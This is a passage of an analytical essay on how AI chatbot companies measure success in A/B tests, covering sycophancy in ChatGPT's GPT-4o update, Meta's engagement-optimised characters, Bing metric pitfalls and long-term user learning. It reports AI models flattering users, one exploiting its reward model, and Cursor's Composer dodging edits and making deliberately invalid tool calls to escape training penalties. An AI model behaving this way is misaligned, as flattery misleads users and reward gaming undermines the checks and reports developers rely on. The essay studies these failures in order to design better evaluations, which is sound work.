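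*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times investigation, added details about the A/B test. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that a version called HH stood out among a handful of tested candidates. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily. Neither OpenAI nor the journalists give figures for the test, so the size of these gains is unknown.

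Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG, the restored version. If GG was the control arm, the A/B test compared a very sycophantic model with one that was already somewhat sycophantic, so even a test that measured flattery would have understated how much more sycophantic ChatGPT had become since the start of the year.

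OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measurement or a tester's judgment. Volunteers would test some updates before launch, and OpenAI would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

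### Why people reward flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how sycophantic replies affect people's judgment and their opinion of the model. The researchers first collected 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 language models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

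Two randomized experiments followed. In the first, 804 people read about such a conflict and then saw either a reply that affirmed the user's actions or one that agreed with the community's verdict. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, and the table shows how much the sycophantic version changed their answers.

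| Outcome | Written conflict | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they (or the user in the story) were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants in both experiments also trusted the sycophantic model more and said they would be more likely to use it again. In the live chat, their rating of how likely they were to use it again was about half a point higher.

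An A/B test could easily detect effects this large. The interval for rated quality in the live chat implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so by the sample-size rule about 150 people per arm would be enough to detect the rise. About 240 per arm would be enough to detect the fall in willingness to repair the conflict. But a company routinely collects ratings and doesn't routinely ask users whether they plan to repair a conflict, so it would detect only the rise in ratings and record an improvement.

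The experiments measured what people said they would do after one conversation, not whether they came back. In the live-chat experiment, nobody outside the chats judged who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so the experiment shows that the chatbot changed people's opinions but not that it made those opinions less accurate. The written conflicts are better evidence of error because the community had already judged the user to be in the wrong.

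Live products show a similar pattern. For example, Claude conversations with the potential to disempower the user receive an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) reports AI researcher John Schulman's observation that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Chatbot users do both when they give a thumbs-up.

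### Use driven by impulse

People don't always want more of what they consume. Someone at a party may empty a bowl of potato chips and hope the host doesn't refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model in which an online platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only what they do.

In the model, a user consumes items such as posts or videos one after another. Each item is worth v on average while the user is still interested, and after each item the interest continues with probability q. To consume an item, the user gives up W, the value of doing something else with the time. With probability p, an item appeals to impulse, and the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise, the user makes a deliberate choice and leaves if no longer interested.

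The user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average while interested. Impulse then adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, which cost time and bring no value. Provided that the visit is worth making at all, this gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

The table applies these formulas to five invented products, with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Product | p | q | Items per session | Net value |
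|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 0.50 | 0.800 | 6 | 9 |
| More interesting | 0.50 | 0.875 | 9 | 15 |
| More compulsive | 0.80 | 0.800 | 9 | 6 |
| Much more compulsive | 0.90 | 0.800 | 14 | 1 |
| Extremely compulsive | 0.95 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third products both lengthen sessions by half, so an A/B test on session length would rate them equally, even though one makes users better off than the current version and the other makes them worse off. A company that kept choosing the more compulsive version would see sessions grow from 6 items to 9 and then to 14. A visit to the last version would have a net value of −9, so a user who foresaw this would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this sudden departure to quitting an addictive product "cold turkey".

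A chatbot reply that ends with an enticing question might appeal to impulse in the same way. The effect may be weaker than in a stream of videos, because the user has to type something to continue.

In the model, a company that wants to make people happy, but judges their happiness by how much they use its product, makes the same mistake as a company that wants to hold their attention. This makes the dispute about OpenAI's motives less important. Lambert argues that the GPT-4o update was a training and evaluation error, and that the people who shape models' behaviour at AI companies aren't thinking about user retention. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team.

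A company can ask users directly what they want to see. Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users to compare posts chosen by its engagement-based ranking with posts from a chronological feed. The engagement-based ranking showed users more anger and hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility but risked showing them more posts they already agreed with.

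### More messages because the task failed

Poor answers can increase use because people try again. For example, a ranking bug at Bing led users to search more. If each of a chatbot's replies has a 50% chance of solving the user's problem, and 80% of users ask again after a failed reply while the rest give up, users send an average of 1.67 messages per problem and 83% of problems get solved. If the chance drops to 40% in a new version, users send 15% more messages (1.92 per problem), but only 77% of problems get solved.

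Users may send fewer messages because a better model solves their problem at once, or because a worse model makes them give up sooner, as may have happened with the lower-rated model in the OpenHands tests. A company therefore can't interpret a rise or fall in message counts without knowing whether users got what they came for.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

OpenAI treated approval and return visits as signs that a model was useful. Meta made engagement the explicit goal of its product for creating AI characters and chatting with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind these characters, eight of which Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024.

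Meta tested each update on randomly assigned users for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm. It used two main metrics. Engagement breadth is the share of days on which a user engaged, averaged over all users in the arm. Engagement depth is a user's total activity over the week, averaged only over users who had any.

Seven of the eight deployed versions raised both metrics. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. These gains are far larger than the typical improvement at Bing. Some of the gains came from new features. Letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7% in a test of version 9. Version 10, which could add images without being asked and had other improvements, raised it by another 2.1%.

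Version 12 failed. Breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta trains its characters with a reward model, which predicts which of two replies people would find more engaging. When Meta compared version 12 with its predecessor on prompts from real users, the reward model rated the new reply higher 70.7% of the time. This win rate had usually been between 50% and 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They now treat a very high win rate as a warning and try to keep it below 65%.

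The live test worked well here because it showed that a higher predicted score had not produced more engagement, but it could not measure whether more engagement was good for users.

Meta also monitored the characters' behaviour, mostly with judge models on fixed sets of prompts. Between the first and last versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. On prompts from users, unnecessary refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. Fewer refusals are a good reason for people to chat more. The rise in positive sentiment is harder to interpret, because a judge model that scores only positivity can't separate encouragement from flattery. Nie and colleagues don't list sycophancy among their main behaviour metrics. The measurements came from offline replies, so they don't show how much each change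 in behaviour contributed to the live gains.

Meta found signs that users reward flattery in their ratings. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. They often gave none to an early clarifying question, even if it led to a good answer later. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings therefore scored flattery highly and scored long answers above questions. Meta used these predictions to help select training examples, but decided not to use them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

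It made the same limited use of predictions that the user would send another message within ten minutes. These predictions have a similar weakness, because a user who writes back to correct a mistake counts the same as one who is enjoying the conversation.

### Averaging only over users who engaged

Engagement depth is also statistically flawed because it averages only over users who engage. The new version can change who those users are, so the comparison between versions is no longer randomized.

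In a hypothetical experiment with 1,000 users in each arm, 500 control users chat and send an average of 10 messages each. With the new version, 50 more people chat and send two messages each, and nobody else's behavior changes. Total messages rise from 5,000 to 5,100, but depth (messages per active user) falls from 10 to 9.3 because the added users are less active. If the new version instead caused 50 people who would have sent two messages each to send none, total messages would fall to 4,900 and depth would rise to 10.9.

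Meta could have avoided this by averaging activity over everyone in the arm, counting inactive users as zero. That average equals depth multiplied by the share of users who engaged at least once. Nie and colleagues don't report this share, and readers can't calculate it from breadth, which also depends on how many days people were active.

The published numbers allow a rough check of whether version 11 increased total activity. If average activity over all users had not changed, the 18.2% gain in depth would mean that the share of users who engaged fell by about 15%. The users who still engaged would then have had to be active on about 23% more days to produce the 4.47% gain in breadth, which is implausible. Version 11 therefore probably did increase total activity, though not necessarily by 18%.

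The result for version 12 is less clear, because the fall in depth alone doesn't prove that anyone lost interest. If the version had attracted 3% more users who each chatted a little less, depth could have fallen by 2.9% with no change in total activity.

### Measuring flattery in a live test

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how a company can add a behaviour metric to an A/B test. In a random sample from early live tests, GPT-5's main chat model had a lower share of sycophantic replies than the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. On a fixed set of prompts chosen to resemble real traffic, its sycophancy score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052.

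This is the kind of measurement the April test lacked, but OpenAI calls it preliminary and gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. OpenAI also used sycophancy scores as a reward when training GPT-5. If the same judge model supplied both the reward and the live measurement, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid what that judge labels as flattery, and the measurement would have missed any subtler flattery. But the judge's false alarms could have made the fall in sycophancy look smaller than it was.

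OpenAI has since added launch evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health. It also uses simulated deployments to inform release decisions. It says this method could measure any property of a model's replies, although it doesn't name sycophancy among its examples.

Some users found the less flattering model cold. In August 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a warmer manner, with phrases such as "Good question", and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. Whether such praise counts as sycophancy depends on the definition given to the judge, so a company can lower the measured rate by narrowing that definition.

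The pressure to raise engagement continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

### The case for trusting users

Engagement metrics still contain useful information. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users' public complaints also helped expose the problem with the April update, which OpenAI's own tests had missed. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the attention to return visits by saying they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Her argument holds in Kleinberg and colleagues' model when impulse plays no part, since longer sessions then do mean happier users. The researchers also warn against assuming that everything with an impulsive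 appeal makes people worse off.

A company that overrules its users can harm them too. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* recounts how OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash, and announced its permanent retirement for February 2026. By then, OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. But according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, one user, Brandon Estrella, said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Neither the lawsuits nor Estrella's account can show how often the model helped or harmed people compared with another model, but a randomized comparison that measured those outcomes could in principle.

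OpenAI publicly justified retiring GPT-4o by its dwindling traffic, saying that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chatted with it each day. This figure was misleading because the low usage partly reflected OpenAI's own choices about access. Only paying users could reach the model, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat.

The April testers were right, but one case doesn't show how reliable such judgments are. If testers have doubts about a model and its launch goes well, nobody writes a public post-mortem. A few employees also can't represent the tastes of hundreds of millions of people. In addition, a company may have commercial or legal reasons to prefer one kind of reply.

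Lambert suggests that the withdrawn GPT-4o may have been a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, users in the A/B test may have judged most of their conversations correctly, and the average hid the failures in the rest. OpenAI could check this by comparing the test arms separately among users whose first prompt after assignment asked for personal advice. It would still need to measure the quality of the advice itself, because these users are the most likely to approve of flattery.

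## What should count as success in an experiment on an AI product?

A bug in a Bing experiment once gave users very poor search results, yet distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. According to the 2012 paper *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, people searched again because the first results hadn't helped, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now more relevant compared with the results. Bing's executives had set query share (Bing's share of all searches) and revenue per search as long-term goals. If Bing had judged experiments by those goals, it would have had a reason to make its results worse.

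Amazon made a similar mistake, according to Greg Linden (2012), who built its shopping-cart recommendations. He recalls that pop-up ads won their A/B tests and stayed on the site for months, until the company could show that they were hurting long-term revenue and customer happiness.

### Splitting queries into their parts

Kohavi and colleagues traced the problem at Bing by writing the number of queries as a product:

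queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

Bing made sessions per user a key component of its overall evaluation criterion because satisfied users should come back more often. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't measure success because the experiment's design fixes it for each arm. Queries per session are ambiguous because they rise when people have to search again, but fall both when people find an answer quickly and when they give up. Bing wanted fewer queries per session only if users still completed their tasks.

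Suppose a bug raises queries per session from 2.0 to 2.3 and lowers sessions per user from 10 to 9.7. Queries per user rise from 20 to 22.3, an apparent gain of about 12%, while sessions per user fall by 3%.

This reasoning works less well for a chatbot. A search engine can do little to create a need for information, so extra visits probably mean people prefer it to a competitor. A chatbot can give people a reason to return by flattering them or keeping them company, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update apparently did.

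### What a criterion has to do

Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, say that metrics must be measurable during the experiment and sensitive enough to respond to real changes. They recommend combining several into one criterion that the company believes drives its long-term objectives. That criterion therefore has to improve when the product does, and a team shouldn't be able to raise it by doing something clearly wrong, such as covering a page with ads.

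These requirements often conflict. Page load time is quick to measure and very sensitive, but a faster page can still show a wrong answer. Whether a user's life went better is much closer to what matters, but no two-week test can measure it.

### Testing a metric on experiments with known answers

A company can check a proposed metric by calculating it for past experiments where the better version is already known. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes how Bing did this with more than 100 experiments, including some with bugs that had hurt users and others run only to learn about user behaviour. A panel of experts and each experiment's owner labelled the change as good or bad for users. They used user studies and feedback as well as metrics, because labels based only on existing metrics would have favoured the metrics Bing wanted to improve. They didn't rely on whether Bing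 had launched the change, because it launched some infrastructure changes that users never noticed and held back early versions of good ideas.

Dmitriev and Wu define a metric's label agreement as

max(N₊, N₋)/N,

where N is the number of labelled experiments, N₊ is the number in which the metric moved significantly in the direction of the label, and N₋ is the number in which it moved significantly the other way. Taking the larger number allows for metrics that should go down, such as loading time. A metric that rarely moves scores poorly even if it is always right.

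Sessions per user had the lowest label agreement of the common metrics that Bing compared. Few changes affected people's search habits strongly enough to show up during a test, although sessions per user seemed the right metric to increase. Queries per user and clicks on ads agreed with the labels better when a decrease was treated as an improvement, as the ranking bug would suggest. A small change in a metric's definition could also matter a great deal. Label agreement for the time until a user's first click on a result tripled when Bing counted only clicks after which the user stayed away for at least 30 seconds.

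Label agreement ignores wrong answers. Suppose that in 100 labelled experiments, metric A is right 34 times and wrong 6 times, while metric B is right 12 times and never wrong. A has the higher agreement, 0.34 against 0.12. But if each right answer adds 1 point and each wrong answer subtracts 4, A scores 34 − 24 = 10 and B scores 12. Dmitriev and Wu mostly used label agreement, because wrong answers at Bing usually had known causes and could be spotted with other metrics. A chatbot company that doesn't measure flattery has no other metric to show that a rise in return visits is misleading.

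A company can create more experiments with known answers by deliberately making its product worse. It could use an older, weaker model to answer 5% of requests in one arm and 10% in another. A good metric should fall in both arms, and further in the second. The Copilot teams already have a similar case, because they tested their model before training it to complete code. A company shouldn't make a chatbot flatter or mislead unsuspecting users just to test a metric, but it can recruit volunteers or use past failures. For example, the GPT-4o update is now known to have made the product worse, so the rise in daily returns in its A/B test would count against that metric.

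### Learning the weights from past tests

A company can also use past experiments to decide how to combine metrics. Suppose two independent metrics each improve by 1.5 standard errors, which is not significant. If both are scaled to have a standard error of 1, their sum improves by 3 and has a standard error of √2. The sum is therefore 2.12 standard errors from zero, which is significant.

Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, learn such combinations for two short-video apps, ShareChat and Moj. If μ is the list of metric averages in an arm and Σ contains the variances and covariances of those averages, the most sensitive weights for a single experiment between A and B are proportional to

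(Σ_A + Σ_B)⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B).

This formula gives more weight to metrics that moved a lot compared with their noise, and it accounts for metrics that largely duplicate each other. But a company needs one set of weights for all its experiments. Choosing the weights that maximize the average z-score (the improvement divided by its standard error) can go wrong, as Jeunen and Ustimenko show with a toy example of two experiments in which the new version is known to be better.

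| Candidate metric | z-score, experiment 1 | z-score, experiment 2 | Average z-score | Average one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 3.50 | 2.70 | 0.015 |
| 3 | −2.58 | 8.00 | 2.71 | 0.498 |

The third metric has the highest average z-score even though its result in one experiment is statistically significant in the wrong direction. Averaging one-sided p-values avoids this, because a wrong result has a p-value close to 1, and even an enormous success in another experiment can't have a p-value below 0 to offset it. Jeunen and Ustimenko also test a steeper penalty for wrong results.

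Jeunen and Ustimenko had 153 comparisons, 58 of them with a known winner, and used only 10 of about 100 metrics to avoid overfitting. The weights that maximized the average z-score sometimes gave statistically significant results in the wrong direction, while the weights based on p-values did not. When the company used such a learned metric alongside its main metric and the best existing substitute, it could reach the same significance with as little as an eighth of the users it needed with the main metric alone. The learned metric by itself missed about as many effects as the best existing substitute, and Jeunen and Ustimenko recommend adding it to other metrics instead of replacing them.

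For a chatbot, the more serious danger is that the known answers may be wrong. ShareChat took most of its known answers from its main metric, such as long-term retention, and from guardrails. If flattery makes people return, a chatbot company that learned weights from retention would give flattery a positive weight, and more data would make that weight more precise without correcting it. The company therefore needs known answers based on whether users were better off, like those at Bing.

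### Measures for a chatbot and a coding assistant

The most direct measure of usefulness is the share of users' tasks that the model completes. Bing's simplest version counted a search as successful if the user clicked a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds. Dmitriev and Wu point out that this misses someone who searches for the time in Rome, reads it on the results page and leaves. Chatbot users read most of their answers without clicking anything, so a user who leaves silently may be satisfied or may have given up. A judge model has to check whether the answer was right and complete, because one that looks for thanks and cheerfulness will count flattered users as successes.

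Repeated or rephrased requests are the chatbot's equivalent of searching again, so a fall is a good sign only if task completion holds up.

For a coding assistant, a more concrete measure is whether users keep its edits. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, calls this the "Keep Rate" and defines it as the share of the agent's code changes that remain after fixed periods. But a model can raise the rate by attempting less. Suppose an old version edits code in 100 tasks and users keep 70 of the edits. A new version edits code in only the 60 easiest tasks, and users keep 48 of those edits. In the other 40 tasks, it asks a question and makes no edits. The rate rises from 70% to 80%, although users get less done. Dividing the number of kept edits by all 100 tasks instead gives 70% for the old version and 48% for the new one.

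Cursor had a version of this problem when it trained its Composer model on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. When monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits, engineers changed the reward. Composer also deliberately made invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded those examples.

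Code that users keep may still be bad. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 sets of changes written with Claude Code, but notes that this result does not show whether quality declines over months of such work.

A company needs behaviour metrics as well as these measures. For flattery, it can measure the share of conversations in which the model praises or agrees without good reason. For falsehood, the judge needs reliable sources to check claims against, because users often can't tell when a claim is false. Dependence is harder to define because it involves the user as well as the model's reply. The company can separately measure model behaviour that encourages dependence, such as discouraging a user from consulting friends, and signs of dependence in what the user writes, such as saying they can't decide anything without the model.

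### One scorecard, decided twice

A hypothetical chatbot test shows how the choice of rule can change the decision. Each arm has 200,000 users. Return visits and signs of dependence are measured over the whole test, and the other measures come from one randomly chosen conversation per user. The example assumes that all labels are correct to keep the arithmetic simple. A weight of 1 is the value of a one-percentage-point increase in the share of conversations with a completed task.

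| Measure | Old version | New version | Change in points (95% interval) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 70.0% | 71.2% | +1.2 ± 0.28 | +1 | +1.20 |
| Request rephrased | 15.0% | 14.4% | −0.6 ± 0.22 | −0.5 | +0.30 |
| User returned the next week | 60.0% | 60.5% | +0.5 ± 0.30 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Flattery | 4.0% | 4.6% | +0.6 ± 0.13 | −1 | −0.60 |
| False statement | 3.00% | 2.85% | −0.15 ± 0.10 | −2 | +0.30 |
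| Signs of dependence | 0.50% | 0.53% | +0.03 ± 0.04 | −5 | −0.15 |

The contributions add up to +1.30. If the six measures were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.8, so the new version is clearly better by the weighted sum. In practice, the analyst would calculate a score for each user so that the interval reflects any correlations. Without return visits, which flattery may have increased, the sum is still +1.05. With return visits included, the decision would change only if the company considered a flattering conversation more than 3.2 times as bad as a completed task is good.

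Suppose the company sets guardrails instead. Flattery must not rise by 0.3 points or more, false statements by 0.2 points or more, or signs of dependence by 0.05 points or more. As in a non-inferiority test, the whole interval has to lie below the limit. The new version easily passes on false statements. It fails on flattery, because even the lower end of the interval, 0.47 points, is above the limit. It also fails on dependence, but there the evidence is inconclusive, because the interval runs from −0.01 to +0.07 and so includes the limit. If the true rise is 0.03 points, the company would need about two million users per arm for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 0.05. The guardrails therefore block a version that would pass under the weighted sum.

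Guardrails also block harmless versions. A version that changes none of the three behaviours might have an 80% chance of passing each guardrail. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all three is 51%. Raising the chance of passing all three to 90% would take about 80% more users.

### What companies say they optimize

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users have done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI also watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) goes further, stating, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

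In the January post, OpenAI also announced tests of ads and promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*, advertisers can now pay by the click. The ranking bug at Bing raised revenue although no advertiser had influenced the results, so ad revenue can be a misleading measure of success even when ads don't influence answers. None of this shows that OpenAI uses revenue to choose between models.

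Neither post defines a completed task or gives the share of conversations that end in one. OpenAI's published figures mostly describe use. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google’s*, the head of ChatGPT's consumer product cites growth in weekly users and search-like queries, much as Bing's executives once cited query share. OpenAI also has an automated system that sorts a monthly sample of one million messages by subject. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), 28.1% of messages in September 2026 sought practical guidance and 21.4% concerned writing. A similar system could label whether ChatGPT completed the task or flattered the user.

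The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a randomly chosen group that got no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway.

In April 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who then led Microsoft's consumer assistant Copilot, told Reuters that his team optimized the rate of successful sessions. *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot* (Dastin, 2025) reports that an AI model helped determine this rate by assessing users' sentiment in anonymized logs. Suleyman said the rate had risen dramatically in four months but declined to give the figure. A rate based on sentiment could also rise because the assistant flatters users. Suleyman has since moved to model development, and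 UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* measures the assistant's progress by how much people use it.

Cursor has disclosed more about individual tests. Jackson and colleagues report that an update to Composer raised the persistence of its edits by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut delay by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or intervals. Cursor also trains Composer on users' reactions, so these results may partly reflect training to elicit good reactions. Cursor gets some protection against this by checking each new version for significant regressions on a separate offline benchmark before release. It also evaluates its agents offline on correctness, code quality, efficiency and how they interact with users.

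### Should one number decide a launch?

Kohavi, Tang and Xu favour a single combined criterion because it gives everyone in the organization the same goal. It also stops a team from searching the results for a metric that happened to improve. Teams are tempted to do this because metrics often conflict. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) describes tests at ShareChat in which people had fewer but longer sessions, or viewed more videos but reacted to fewer.

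They propose instead counting a test as a success if any one of a small set of metrics improves significantly after a Bonferroni correction. At ShareChat, the right set reduced missed effects by 35%. The rule suits metrics that, like theirs, have never contradicted the company's main metric. In the invented scorecard, the new version would pass because it completes more tasks, regardless of its flattery.

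*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) warns that good metrics don't guarantee good decisions, because people can misinterpret them. A single total makes one kind of misinterpretation easier, since a score of +1.30 looks the same whether or not it includes a rise in flattery. Composer's reward didn't properly measure how often it made edits, but Cursor's engineers also tracked this separately, which is how they discovered that it was avoiding edits.

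A weakness of guardrails is that a small difference can decide whether a version passes. In the example, a version known to raise flattery by 0.29 points would pass without penalty, while one known to raise it by 0.31 points would be disqualified. A weighted sum handles such differences more sensibly, but the company must choose a weight for each harm. Past experiments can help it decide how many rephrased requests are as bad as one failed task, but they can't determine how many completed tasks would make up for one more dependent user. For a guardrail, the company only has to decide the largest increase it will accept.

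It therefore makes sense to measure usefulness with a weighted sum, set guardrails for a few serious behaviours, and let a tester's objection block a launch, as OpenAI now does. As with priors, the company has to fix the weights and limits before the test, because a team could otherwise change them afterwards to pass a version that had failed. In the invented example, the new version would pass if the team raised the limit for flattery to 0.8 points and the limit for dependence to 0.08.

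## How can an experiment see effects that take months to appear?

Even a well-chosen scorecard covers only the test period. The Copilot tests ran for 5 to 14 days and Meta's for 7, while users were still getting used to the new version. Their response to the same version can change later.

User learning is any change in people's response to a version that comes from using it. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) counts two well-known patterns as user learning. A novelty effect is early enthusiasm that fades, as when people play with a new image feature for a few days. Initial resistance to change, or a primacy effect, occurs when people's habits still suit the old version. Someone who has learned to get short answers from the old model may need weeks to adjust their prompts to the new one. Learning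 can also build slowly from nothing, as when users discover that a confident-sounding model is often wrong.

The table gives invented effects of three new versions on the number of days users are active, compared with the old version.

| New version | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image feature (novelty) | +3.0% | +1.8% | +0.8% | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| Unfamiliar style (initial resistance) | −2.0% | −0.5% | +0.6% | +1.0% | +1.0% |
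| Confident errors (slow learning) | 0.0% | −0.2% | −0.5% | −1.0% | −1.9% |

A seven-day test measures only the effects in the first column. Its results would overstate the lasting benefit of the image feature sixfold, lead to the rejection of the unfamiliar style, and show no problem with the version that makes confident errors.

### When the mix of users changes

An analyst might look for these patterns by plotting the effect day by day, but the plot can slope even when nobody's response has changed. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people who use a chatbot daily and 7,000 who use it once a week, 1,000 on each day. The new version raises satisfaction by 4 percentage points among the daily users and has no effect on the weekly users. On the first day, the test enrolls 1,000 users of each kind in each arm, and the average effect is 2 points. By the seventh day, it has enrolled all the weekly users,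 and the average effect across everyone enrolled has fallen to 0.5 points, as it might if a novelty effect were wearing off.

New arrivals can also hide a real change in the effect over time. If equal numbers of users start on the image feature each week, the average effect across all of them in the fourth week is 1.7%, twice the effect on those who have had it for four weeks. The analyst should therefore group users by the date they entered the test and count time from that date.

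Grouping by entry date doesn't help if one version drives more people away. In a simulation based on 14 days of clicks from 41,768 users, Simionato and colleagues added a temporary rise in ad clicks and made users in the treatment arm leave sooner. Among users who stayed, clicks rose at first and then returned to normal, so the change looked harmless. But the total clicks expected over each user's remaining time on the service fell, because users left sooner. Since the simulation assumed these earlier departures, it shows that such a reversal is possible but not how common it is.

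An analyst can count people who left as zeros when measuring clicks or messages, but not when measuring how the model behaves. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users ask mostly factual questions and the model flatters them in 5% of their conversations, while the other 200 ask about their own work and it flatters them in 20%. The average is 8%. Now suppose a new version flatters each group as often as the old one did but drives away half of the factual group, perhaps because it is slow. The average among the remaining users rises to 10%, while counting the 400 who left as zeros lowers it to 6%, even though the model treats each user the same way as before. One check is to replay both versions on prompts that all the users wrote before the test, including those who later left.

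### Separating learning from the immediate effect

Running the same test for several months gives users time to learn, but the difference between the arms still mixes learning with the version's immediate effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe this problem in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, a study of whether Google users learn to ignore the ads beside search results. The immediate effect of showing more ads changes with the season and with other updates to the search engine. Even small changes in this effect can be larger than the learning, and the team found it practically impossible to remove them by statistical modelling.

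A post-period can measure user learning. When the test ends, the company gives both arms the same version and keeps comparing them. Any remaining difference must come from what the two groups experienced during the test. The disadvantage is that the team can't measure user learning until the test ends, which may take months.

The cookie-cookie-day method gives results along the way. Google identified users by cookies, small files stored in their browsers. One group of cookies gets the new version every day. Each day, the software also draws a fresh random group from a large pool that normally gets the old version, and gives it the new version for that day only. Both groups then see the same thing on the same day, but only one of them is used to it. Writing T₀(t) for the average on day t among users who have had the new version since the start, and Tₜ(t) for the average among those who get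 it that day for the first time,

learning by day t = T₀(t) − Tₜ(t).

Suppose both groups click on 10% of ads at the start. Three months later, the long-exposed group clicks on 8.5% and the fresh group on 9.4%. Learning accounts for the 0.9-point difference between them. The fresh group's rate also fell by 0.6 points, so that part of the decline must have another cause, such as the season.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Each change gradually moved people's willingness to click towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. Google used such studies, usually about three months long, to build a model that predicts a change's long-term effect from ad quality, which Google can measure immediately. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by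 about half over two years, and the team reports that this benefited both users and the business. A short test could have supported adding ads instead, because more ads bring in more money until people learn to ignore them.

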